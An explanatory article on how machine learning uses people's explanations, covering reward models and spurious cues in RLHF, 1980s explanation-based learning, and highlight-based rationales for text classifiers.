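# Learning from people's explanations of their preferences

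## What does an explanation tell a learner that a label does not?

Learning from explanations is a branch of machine learning in which people give reasons along with their answers and a program trains on both. Ordinary training uses only the answers, such as whether a person marked a film review as positive or negative, or which of two chatbot replies they picked as better. The person usually knows more than that, for example which sentence in the review decided their answer, or that the rejected reply contained a wrong date. Researchers have tried to use this extra knowledge since the 1980s, first in programs that manipulated symbols and more recently in training large language models.

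*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) defines an explanation as an answer to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" The same question can be asked about a choice between two options, so an explanation can be anything a person adds to a label or choice to say why they made it. Researchers often call this a rationale. Whether it is worth collecting depends on what information the label leaves out.

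### Preference comparisons and reward models

A preference comparison records which of two options a person preferred, such as two answers to the same question or two recordings of a robot at work. Developers use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect preference comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and it deals with style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

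A reward model takes in an option and puts out a single number, the reward, which stands for how good the option is. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a score. People never supply these scores, only choices, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

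$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 2 and the probability that the person chooses A is 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.13 here if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B.

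The formula is more a convention than a necessity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces it to matching players in games and argues that a reward model only has to put options in the right order, which other training objectives can also achieve. The rest of this section does not depend on which objective is used. Some developers also record how strongly a person preferred the winner, but a strong preference reveals no more about the person's reason than a weak one. Meta's Llama 2 used that strength in training, and according to Lambert the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements.

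### Where labels leave the answer open

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that was also turned into simulated robot experiments. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box. Size and colour predict the choice equally well, so a reward model can fit all the data using colour alone. If the model then compares a large blue box with a small red one, it may give the small red one a higher reward.

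Colour is a spurious cue here, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. The pair with the colours swapped is a shifted test, which uses data where spurious cues from training no longer hold.

Now add a third feature. Suppose the large red box always stands against a white wall and the small blue box against a grey one. Let the reward be a weighted sum of size, colour and background, with each feature worth 1 for the winning value (large, red, white) and 0 for the losing one. The difference in reward between the two boxes is then w_size + w_colour + w_background. Only this sum enters the Bradley-Terry formula, so the data cannot determine how the sum divides among the features. Here is what three different reward models predict when each puts a weight of 2 on a single feature:

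| All weight on | Training pair: probability of choosing the large red box | Shifted pair, same wall behind both: probability of choosing the large blue box over the small red one |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Colour | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Background | 0.88 | 0.50 |

An even split, with two thirds on each feature, also gives 0.88 on the training pair but only 0.50 on the shifted one. More comparisons of the same kind increase the sum but don't change the split.

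The missing information can be measured in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Hwang and colleagues point out that a comparison conveys at most one bit. Suppose the learner starts with six equally likely candidates: the person cares about size, colour or background, and in each case may like either of the two values. The first label cuts six to three, or the first few labels do if the person sometimes slips. Further labels on such pairs rule out nothing more, because the three remaining candidates all predict them equally well. A true reason, such as "because it is larger", cuts the three to one, a gain of log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits.

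Different pairs can show whether size, colour or background explains the person's choice. For example, the person could choose between a large blue box against a grey wall and a small red box against a white one. If they choose the large box, size is the answer. If they choose the small one, a second well-chosen pair can distinguish colour from background. If the three explanations are equally likely and the person makes no mistakes, this takes an average of only 5/3 labels. But someone must first suspect that colour and background might matter, and must be able to create or find the right pairs. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had a program select the most informative comparisons from a fixed set of recordings. Its average return was higher than the standard method's in all six of their small grid-world tasks,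 although they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. No selection rule helps if the set contains no pair that breaks the correlation.

Correlations in collected data are rarely perfect, but even a large number of labels may not teach a model which of two correlated features matters. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to 52,326 simulated comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The reward model got 97.6% of held-out comparisons right, but a robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model got 92.8% right and the robot succeeded about 1% of the time. The feeding robot failed because nearly all the recordings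 showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, where the distance between spoon and mouth and the signed difference in their positions decrease together. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference, which keeps decreasing past zero, so it gave its highest scores for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

The high scores on held-out comparisons are worrying because those comparisons could not expose the mistake. They came from the same source as the training data and contained the same cues. Only a test under different conditions can expose it. In these experiments, conditions changed when the robot, seeking reward, moved into positions that the recordings had barely covered.

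In text, the features most often suspected of misleading reward models are length, formatting and flattery. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) adds keywords to the list of features that earn reward regardless of quality. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for such cues in the comparisons themselves, automatically searching for features that separate chosen from rejected answers in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences. In one of its six subsets, nine of the ten strongest features were unrelated to particular words and mostly concerned length and formatting. In another subset, none of 95 candidate features held up. The search did not involve a reward model, so it shows that some of the data contains shortcuts a model could learn, but not whether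 any given model learns them.

### The forms an explanation can take

The simplest form of explanation is the highlight, where a person marks the words or image regions that support a label. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) gives an example from a task in which people judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the first sentence, a blond child kneels on a couch, and in the second, the child has brown hair. The highlighted words are "blond" and "brown".

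Highlights can only mark what the annotator is shown. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, pairs a sentence about a dog running on a track with one about the dog running around its yard. The explanation for the contradiction is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, which an annotator can state in free text but not by highlighting words. Free text that gives the reason for preferring one option to another is a stated reason. The review also includes a class of structured explanations, which follow a set form such as a chain of facts leading to the answer.

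The box example makes it easy to measure how the forms of explanation differ. A highlight drawn around the box rules out the wall but covers both the box's size and its colour, so two of the three candidates remain and the gain is about 0.6 bits instead of 1.6. A list of relevant features tells the learner more, because the person can tick "size" on a menu and leave "colour" and "background" blank. But someone has to write the menu first, and it is useless if the feature that matters is missing. The stated reason "because it is larger" needs no menu, but it needs a program that can connect the word "larger" to something in the picture. That is hard for a reward model that may have confused size with colour to begin with.

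People can also explain a preference by editing an example just enough to change its correct label, which produces a counterfactually revised example. Here the person would shrink the box in the winning picture until it could no longer hold the toys, leaving the red paint and the white wall unchanged. The edited picture would then belong with the losers, and the two pictures would form a pair that the original data lacked, in which only the size of the box differs. A reward that depends on colour or background gets the edited picture wrong.

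### Where an explanation enters training

Hase and Bansal sort the methods by whether the explanation serves as an input, a target or a prior, meaning something that shifts which models training favours. The prior category contains two rather different techniques, constraining the model and creating new labelled data, so it is easier to think of four roles.

An explanation can be given to the model as input, along with the example, before it predicts the label. But once the model is in use, there is usually nobody to explain each new case. Written explanations also tend to give away the answer, so a model that uses them may look accurate only because a person has already done the labelling. One remedy is for the model to retrieve explanations that people gave for earlier, similar examples.

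An explanation can be an additional target for the model to predict. The model learns to produce both the label and the explanation, using most of the same parameters for each, in the hope that whatever it uses to name size will also be used to choose the box. This isn't guaranteed, because a network could in principle learn to write "because it is larger" while still choosing by colour, using different parts of the network for each.

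Using the explanation as a constraint on training is more direct. For highlights, Hartmann and Sonntag write the training loss as the ordinary penalty for wrong labels plus a second penalty, which grows with the distance between the importance the person gave to each word and the importance the model gives it. In the weighted sum from the box example, infinitely many combinations of weights keep w_size + w_colour + w_background at 2, and ordinary training can arrive at any of them. Adding a penalty on w_colour² + w_background², which the stated reason would justify, leaves only one combination, with 2 on size and 0 on the others. Penalising all three squares equally, as a developer without the reason might do to keep weights small, leads to the even split, which does no better than chance on the colour-swapped pair.

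An explanation can also be used to produce new labelled data. A program translates "because it is larger" into a labelling function, a small rule that labels some examples and leaves the rest unlabelled. The rule can then label pairs that no person has looked at, including pairs where the larger box is blue. Counterfactually revised examples are already labelled data, so they don't need to be translated.

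When Hartmann and Sonntag surveyed the field, it was still an open question which place is best for which form of explanation. They found almost no studies that compared the options.

### Redundant or false

The figure of 1.6 bits depends on the generous assumptions that the learner had no idea which feature mattered and that the reason was true.

The assumption of ignorance is doubtful for modern language models, which have absorbed a great deal of text before anyone shows them a preference comparison. Hase and Bansal raise the possibility that, for some tasks, the model already knows or could infer anything people can explain. A model that has read about toys and storage might guess that size matters. If it starts with a probability of 0.9 on size and 0.05 on each of the others, a true reason provides about 0.6 bits of information on average. The explanation is then largely redundant, and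 the annotator's time might have gone into more labels.

A person can make the correct choice but explain it badly. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) takes examples from a large collection of written explanations and shows annotators merely repeating the sentence they were judging or giving reasons that do not support the label. Explanations are also often incomplete, as *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) notes, and name only some of the causes. Someone who wants a large box may also want a sturdy one but not think to mention it. A person may also sincerely give a reason that played no part in the choice, which psychologists call confabulation.

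If stated reasons are right four times in five and otherwise name one of the two wrong features at random, their average value falls from 1.6 bits to about 0.7. That is still more than another label on the same kind of pair would add. But a learner that treats every reason as correct will learn the wrong feature one time in five, and no label in the data will reveal the error because all three features fit the training pairs equally well.

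## How did early AI programs learn from one explained example?

In the 1980s, researchers built programs that worked out for themselves why something was an example of a concept, which avoided the errors that can come from taking people's reasons on trust. A person gave the program one example and said what it was an example of, such as a cup. The program used rules it already had to prove that the object was a cup, then turned the proof into a general rule for recognising cups. This method is called explanation-based learning, and in its literature "explanation" usually means the program's proof, not something a person said.

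Two papers from 1986 set out the method. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a single procedure that covered several existing programs. *Explanation-Based Learning* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986), a reply in the next issue of the same journal, raised six objections and proposed an alternative version. Mitchell and colleagues contrasted the approach with similarity-based learning, which compares many examples to find what the positive ones share and the negative ones lack. Similarity-based learning needs a lot of data, and the program cannot justify the rule it learns.

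### The four inputs

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of a cup, which they adapted from an earlier program by Winston and others. The method needs four inputs.

The goal concept defines the thing to be learned. Here, a cup is any open vessel that is liftable and stable. This definition describes what a cup does, so it is not much use to a vision system, because liftability isn't visible in an image.

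The training example is one object that fits the definition, and its description. The object, OBJ1, is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow. The description also gives its colour and its owner, Edgar.

The program uses the domain theory, a set of rules and facts about the subject, to connect the description to the definition. One rule is that anything light with a handle is liftable.

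The operationality criterion specifies which terms the learned rule may use, so that the program can apply it efficiently. A vision system's rule for recognizing cups, for example, may use structural features such as handles and flat bottoms. Without this criterion, the program would have nothing to learn, because the goal concept already defines a cup correctly. DeJong and Mooney objected to fixing the criterion in advance and wanted the program to compute it as it ran.

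### From one cup to a rule

The program first proves that OBJ1 is a cup. The definition has three parts, and the domain theory has a rule for each:

| What a cup must be | Rule in the domain theory | Facts about OBJ1 that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Liftable | Anything light with a handle is liftable | OBJ1 is light and has HANDLE-1 |
| Stable | Anything with a flat bottom is stable | OBJ1 has BOTTOM-1, which is flat |
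| Open vessel | Anything with an upward-pointing hollow is an open vessel | OBJ1 has CONCAVITY-1, which points upwards |

The proof uses all the facts in the last column. It doesn't use the colour or the owner, so the program drops both. It then replaces the names of this particular object and its parts with variables, which gives the rule:

*If x is light, and x has a part h that is a handle, a part b that is a flat bottom and a part c that is an upward-pointing hollow, then x is a cup.*

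The program can rule out colour from one example because no rule in the theory connects colour to lifting, standing or holding a drink. A program that only compared examples would also need a cup of another colour, just as the reward model that confused size with colour needed a large blue box.

Replacing names with variables is not always enough. In another example, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another from a single case, a box on an end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. In the program's theory, end tables have an assumed weight of 5. The box is lighter than the table, so the stack is safe. The weight of 0.1 is specific to this box, and the program needs a condition that works for other boxes, so it works backwards from the conclusion to find what each step of the proof requires. Stacking x on y is safe if x is lighter than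 y. The weight of x is its volume times its density, and the weight of y is 5 if y is an end table. The learned rule is therefore that x can go on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5. Mitchell and colleagues call this process goal regression. They point out that a similarity-based method would have to consider vast numbers of simpler, irrelevant features before it reached the product of volume and density.

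The learned rule covers only the cases that the same proof covers. The original definition of safe stacking also allowed stacking anything on an object that isn't fragile, but the proof didn't use that option, so the rule leaves it out. Similarly, the cup rule excludes a foam cup with no handle. Kedar-Cabelli proposed explaining a second example and merging the two proofs. A ceramic mug is graspable because it has a handle, and a foam cup is graspable because it is conical, so the merged rule accepts either feature.

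### What people contributed

People wrote the definition of a cup and the domain theory, but they didn't tell the program why OBJ1 was a cup. Any mistake in the theory could carry over into the rules the program derived from it.

DeJong and Mooney preferred programs that observe an expert solving a problem and then work out why each step was possible. They saw it as an advantage that no one had to ask experts for their reasons, because getting experts to articulate their methods had become a bottleneck in building knowledge-based systems. Explaining an observed solution is also easier than solving the problem from scratch, but the program may learn the expert's inefficient methods. If it observes someone making a glass bulb wastefully and its theory includes a better way to blow glass, it should substitute the better way before it generalises.

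They also considered hints, using a deliberately fanciful example in which a program that knows physics looks for a way to turn electricity into light. The hint "try tungsten" makes the incandescent bulb much easier to invent and the neon light less likely. The program still has to prove from its theory that tungsten works, so a bad hint may waste time but cannot produce a false rule if the theory is sound. Mostow's program FOO used no examples and instead turned general advice about the card game Hearts into instructions that a player could carry out.

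Winston's original cup program, ANALOGY, accepted explanations without checking them. It had no general rules, only descriptions of familiar objects with notes on which feature caused which property. For example, a brick was stable because of its flat bottom, and a suitcase was liftable because of its handle. ANALOGY applied these causal links to all other objects.

DeJong and Mooney described a "pail-cup", a cup with a suitcase handle, which passes the program's test for a cup even though the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. Adding "can be drunk from" to the definition doesn't solve the problem, because the program would also have to check whether lifting the cup interferes with drinking from it, and checking every possible interaction of this kind would take far too long. They suggested letting the program make the mistake and then search its proof for the step that caused it,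 although they knew of no program that did this yet.

### Imperfect theories

The pail-cup is one example of a general problem. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that for most real-world tasks it is unrealistic to expect a program to start with a theory strong enough to prove what it needs. No theory of economics can prove why a particular share doubled in price over a year. The rules of chess are complete, but proving from them that an opening move leads to a win or a draw would take an impossible amount of computation. A theory can also contradict itself. The stacking theory assumes that end tables weigh 5, but it also calculates weight from volume and density, so it gives a table with a volume of 8 and a density of 1 weights of both 5 and 8.

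Researchers were still struggling with this requirement five years later. In a review of Steven Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf (1991) called requiring a complete and correct theory untenable wherever knowledge is partial and events are unpredictable. He also thought it too restrictive to treat every explanation as a proof, because people learn a great deal from experience that they could never derive from a theory.

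### Faster, but no better informed

Even with a perfect theory, the program can learn only what the theory already implies. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) counts a program as knowing everything that follows logically from what it has been told, however long that would take to work out. By that definition, explanation-based learning adds no knowledge.

Dietterich's example is LEX2, a program that learned which steps to try when solving integrals. From one solved problem, ∫7x² dx, it could work out that moving the constant outside is useful for any integral of the form ∫r₁·x^r₂ dx, provided r₂ is not −1. But LEX2 already had all the rules of integration it needed and, with enough time, could have solved those integrals by trying every step, so learning only made it faster. He calls this symbol-level learning, meaning that performance improves while knowledge stays the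 same.

He contrasts LEX2 with MRS, a database that draws logical conclusions from the facts people type in. Given only that all men are mortal, MRS could not determine whether Homer was mortal. It could once someone added that Homer was a man, so it had learned something from a new outside fact. A person who says they chose a box "because it is larger" also supplies an outside fact. The cup program received nothing comparable. Even the label was redundant, since the program could prove from the description that OBJ1 was a cup.

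Mitchell and colleagues accepted that their method only draws out what the program already knows implicitly, but they found that description somewhat misleading, because anyone who knows the rules of chess knows the perfect strategy in principle, but learning to play well is still hard. They also explained that an example is useful even when a program could do without one, because it directs the program's effort to the kinds of object that exist. A program that derived structural rules from the definition of a cup alone would in effect be designing every possible cup, including many that nobody will ever make.

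Dietterich was not entirely happy with his conclusion either, because it implied that a grandmaster gains no knowledge from years of study. He therefore divided the grandmaster into two systems. One knows the rules and could search through every game, while the other stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The second system gains knowledge, even though the grandmaster as a whole does not.

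### When learned rules cost more than they save

If speed is the only benefit, a learned rule has to save more time than it takes to check, because a problem solver must check whether each rule applies before using it. Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to check and the program checks it 100 times per problem, which takes 200 milliseconds in total. If the rule helps with one problem in ten and saves a second when it does, it saves an average of only 100 milliseconds per problem. Even though the rule is correct, it slows the program by an average of 100 milliseconds per problem. Fifty such rules would add an average of 5 seconds per problem.

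Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, warned that rules learned this way may not be useful in practice. This is called the utility problem: the rules must save more time in total than it takes to check whether they apply. Minton's earlier program MORRIS, described in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (1985), kept a piece of a plan only if it was often used or helped with a difficult part of a problem.

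His later program, PRODIGY, learned rules for choosing what to try next when solving a problem. It first simplified each new rule so that it was faster to check. It then monitored the rule in use and discarded it if checking it took more time than it was estimated to save. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. That was close to the speed-up from hand-written rules. Both the simplifying and the discarding were critical to the result.

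Zito-Wolf questioned Minton's measurements. A rule that eliminates options at every decision should save proportionally more on longer problems, because the number of combinations grows exponentially, but Minton's results did not clearly show this. Zito-Wolf also noted that ineffective rules can reduce the savings credited to good ones, which may lead the program to misjudge both. A later system, *COMPOSER*, used the same planner but changed how it gathered statistics on rules and how it added new rules.

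The utility problem also occurred outside explanation-based learning. In *The General Utility Problem in Machine Learning*, Holder (1990) saw a similar pattern in programs that learn from data, where uncontrolled learning can produce inaccurate rules that then need pruning.

### Combining theories with data

Programs that learned from data had the opposite strengths. Dietterich describes AQ11, which derived rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. It needed no theory of soybeans, but the examples could not prove that its rules were correct. Mitchell and colleagues expected that combining the two approaches would be essential wherever theories were imperfect.

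Lebowitz's program UNIMEM started with the data. It searched the voting records of members of the US Congress for patterns, such as midwestern members voting for farm subsidies. It then tried to explain each pattern using a theory of the subject, which could help weed out coincidences. A program could also work in the reverse order, explaining each example first, dropping the irrelevant details, and then comparing the generalised examples. This should take fewer examples than comparing them in raw form, but the final rule would again go beyond what the program could prove.

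Researchers were still pursuing such combinations in the late 1990s. *Using Multi-Strategy Learning to Improve …*, a dissertation, describes Scope, a system that learned rules to help a planner choose between ways of refining a plan. Scope used explanations to narrow the search and examples to find the rules. The goal was to produce better plans and to produce them faster.

In a combined method, a theory can be useful without proving anything. Mitchell and colleagues note that even a weak theory of economics suggests that a company's cash on hand might affect its share price and that its president's middle initial probably does not. That is enough for a learner to decide which features to look at first, and a person can provide that kind of guidance without writing a theory.

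## Does marking the evidence for a label improve a text classifier?

Highlighting is one way to tell a program which words matter. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) tried this on film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. From a collection of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, one of them took 1,800 and highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. The guidelines gave "the romance was enchanting" as an example. Each review received eight or nine highlights on average.

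### Learning from deleted highlights

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that here gives each word a weight and scores a review by adding up the weights of its words. It labels a review positive if the score is above zero. Training looks for small weights that give every positive review a score of at least 1 and every negative review a score of −1 or less, and adds a penalty for each review that falls short.

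To bring in the highlights, they made weaker copies of each review by deleting one highlight at a time. A copy contains less evidence for the label, so the classifier should be less confident about it, although it need not change its verdict. They added this as a constraint:

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \ge \mu(1 - \xi)$$

Here w is the list of word weights, x is the original review, v is the copy with a highlight deleted, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin µ is how far the score must fall. The slack ξ, which is zero or more, lets the classifier miss the margin for a penalty.

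Suppose a positive review contains only two words that matter, "enchanting" and "Venice", and each counts as 1. The two weights must add up to at least 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the annotator then highlights "enchanting". The copy without it contains only "Venice", so the drop in score equals the weight of "enchanting". With µ set to 0.8 and no slack, the best weights become 0.8 for "enchanting" and 0.2 for "Venice". The word "Venice" would then wrongly raise the score of a bad review of another film set there by only 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the classifier kept a weight of 0.6 on "enchanting", it would need a slack of 0.25, because 0.6 is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25). Developers can reduce the penalty for this slack when they think the highlights are unreliable.

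### Accuracy and annotation time

Zaidan and colleagues tested the classifier on 200 reviews that they had kept out of training. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later added results for much smaller training sets, using the same annotator's highlights:

| Reviews used for training | Accuracy with labels only | Accuracy with labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 65.4% |
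| 100 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 92.2% |

With 1,600 reviews, highlights reduced errors by about a third. The experiments used the collection's original labels, so highlighting cannot have helped by making annotators label more carefully. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave most of the benefit, with 89.2% accuracy at 800 reviews and 91.7% at 1,600.

The unmarked text was useful too. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed, and both did worse than one trained on whole reviews.

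Highlighting takes time that annotators could spend labelling more reviews. Zaidan and colleagues timed four people. Three took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label and highlight as to label alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If highlighting doubles the time, annotators could label and highlight 800 reviews or just label 1,600 in the same time. Accuracy is 89.3% with the 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5% with the 1,600 labelled ones, a difference of less than two reviews in a test set of 200, so on these figures the two approaches are about equal. Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews would be more efficient, since it gives almost the same accuracy in three quarters of the time. For the annotator who took 4.5 times as long, labelling more reviews would probably have been better.

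People also differed in what they marked. One annotator highlighted an average of 5 phrases per review and another 11, although most of these phrases overlapped with ones someone else had marked. In a few cases, two annotators used the same phrase to support opposite labels. One example was a sentence about a film that had numerous flaws but all came together.

### A model of how annotators highlight

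Deleting a phrase is easy when a classifier's only input is which words are present, but deleting part of an image is harder. For example, the crossing lines in a handwritten 8 distinguish it from a 0, and turning those pixels white or black would create new shapes instead of removing the evidence. Zaidan and Eisner therefore replaced the deletions with a model of how a person chooses what to highlight.

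They trained it by maximising the product of two probabilities for each review:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot p_\phi(r \mid x, y, \theta)$$

The first is the probability of the label y given the review x, using word weights θ. The second is the probability that the annotator would produce the highlights r, given x, y and θ. Because both depend on θ, the highlights can change the weights. If an annotator keeps marking "enchanting" in positive reviews, a higher weight on "enchanting" makes those highlights more probable.

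The annotator's habits, φ, include how strongly a word's weight affects its chance of being highlighted. In a positive review, a weight of 0.13 on "succeeds" made the odds of highlighting it seven times those of a word with zero weight. The habits also include the usual shape of a highlight, such as a preference for whole phrases that end at a full stop. Accounting for this shape keeps the classifier from giving "the" a high weight just because it sits inside a marked phrase.

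A set of 100 reviews contains 100 labels but about 74,000 words that are either highlighted or not, so at first the classifier became better at predicting highlights and worse at predicting labels. Zaidan and Eisner corrected this by reducing the highlight term to between 1/50 and 1/300 of its full strength. They also prevented the model from learning directly that people tend to highlight "great", because it could then have predicted the highlights without changing the weight of "great" in the classifier.

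With 100 training reviews, highlights from the original annotator raised accuracy from 71% to 76%, compared with 72% to 75% for the deletion method. The gains with three other annotators were 3, 6 and 4 points. Results were usually best when the model of highlighting and the highlights came from the same person. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that highlights produced by a program helped as much as human ones. At least for film reviews, then, a program may be able to supply some of the information people provide by highlighting.

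### Highlighted sentences in neural networks

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) was the first paper to use highlights in a neural text classifier. Its network turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's content. The network first learns from the highlights to estimate the probability that a sentence is evidence for a positive label, evidence for a negative label, or neutral. It then multiplies each vector by the larger of the sentence's two evidence probabilities, adds up the results, and uses the total to classify the text. A sentence with a 70% chance of being positive evidence and a 10% chance of being negative evidence gets a weight of 0.7, while a line of plot summary with a 5% chance of each gets 0.05.

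Networks can also learn sentence weights from document labels alone, a technique called attention, so Zhang and colleagues tested a version that did this. On film reviews, the network trained on highlights scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the version with learned attention and 87.1% for one that weighted every sentence equally. The 2007 deletion method scored 88.9% on the same test.

Zhang and colleagues also used four sets of medical articles in which experts had judged whether a clinical trial was at risk of bias, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting. The articles averaged about 300 sentences, and most had no highlighted sentences. Highlights still improved accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points over learned attention. They suggest that marking the important sentences helps most in long documents, where most of the text is irrelevant to the label.

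### Sufficient and necessary evidence

By 2019, many groups were training models to highlight the evidence for their predictions, but the groups used different data and measures. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with human highlights into a common format and proposed two tests of whether a model's highlights reflect the text it used to make its prediction.

The sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted text and measures how far the model's probability for its original answer falls. The necessity test, called comprehensiveness, deletes the highlighted text and measures the same fall. Suppose a model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. If the probability is 85% with the highlights alone, the sufficiency score is 0.05, and a low score is good because the highlights were nearly enough to produce the original probability. If it is 40% without them,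 the necessity score is 0.50, and a high score is good because the model relied on the deleted text.

A model can highlight the same words a person would without having relied on them for its prediction. On film reviews, the words with the most attention matched human highlights better than those chosen by LIME, a method that finds important words by repeatedly altering the text and measuring how the prediction changes. But deleting the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.13 for the words with the most attention.

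DeYoung and colleagues also trained one type of model with and without human highlights. It has an extractor that selects words and a predictor that sees only those words. Training with the highlights brought the model's selections closer to people's but did little for its labels. On e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the overlap between the model's selections and people's rose from 0.38 to 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the score for correct labels rose only from 0.903 to 0.917. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, the overlap rose from zero to 0.23 and the label score barely changed.

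### Why highlights often help little

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, looked for the reason. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, and three of the ERASER datasets. In one of them, MultiRC, the model reads a passage and decides whether a proposed answer to a question is true. In one passage, Susan calls all her friends to invite them to a party, and the question is how many people she called. An extractor trained without human highlights failed to select the sentence saying that she has five friends, and the model rejected the correct answer. The model accepted that answer when it was given only the text that a person had highlighted.

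Across MultiRC, BERT was right 68% of the time on full passages and 74% on human highlights alone, so the highlights contained useful information. They were not always enough, because BERT would have got about a quarter of the 26% it missed right from the full passage. People leave things out because they can fill the gaps themselves. In a FEVER example, the claim was that the film company Legendary Entertainment belonged to Warner Bros., and the annotator didn't mark the statement that the company had belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016.

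High accuracy on highlights can also be misleading. The e-SNLI annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction but could mark words only in the second for a neutral pair. The position of the highlights can therefore reveal the label, which is probably why a model trained on them scored nearly 100%.

Human highlights are not available when the model is in use, so an extractor has to predict them. Carton and colleagues tested how accurate the extractor needed to be by removing words from the human highlights or adding irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, the highlights were no better than the full passage once about 40% of their words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Ordinary training treats both mistakes as equally bad, and the extractor it produced found only 53% of the words people had highlighted, too few to be useful by this measure.

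They then made three changes that reduced the damage from missing words. They penalised missed words more heavily than unnecessary ones, selected whole sentences, and let the predictor see the full text with the selected words tagged instead of hiding everything else. A further idea, ignoring human highlights that were insufficient for BERT, did not help, possibly because it left less training data. The table compares ordinary training on highlights with the best combination for each dataset:

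| Dataset | BERT, labels only | Ordinary training on highlights | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Ordinary training on highlights lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets. Careful use of highlights raised accuracy by 3.1 points on MultiRC and 1.3 on FEVER, but the 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues tried 72 variants each on MultiRC and FEVER and 36 on e-SNLI, so choosing the best variants may have somewhat inflated these results.

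### What highlights are still useful for

Recent experiments continue to show mixed results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four language models on 14 tasks while penalizing attention to words not marked as evidence. Each model's average performance improved on only six to eight tasks. The gains were consistent across runs in about 10 of the 56 model-task combinations, each of which had only three runs. A highlight's sufficiency score did not predict whether it would help.

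The most encouraging result was in recognising sentences that contain an argument. Highlights improved BERT's score by 1% on the topics it had trained on and by 14% on new topics. The new topics were a shifted test, because words about the minimum wage may signal an argument in one set of debates and be useless in the next. Highlights should help most in such cases, by directing the model to the wording of arguments instead of their subjects. But only one of the four models, BERT, benefited in this way, and all four are tiny by current standards, with 110 to 160 million parameters.

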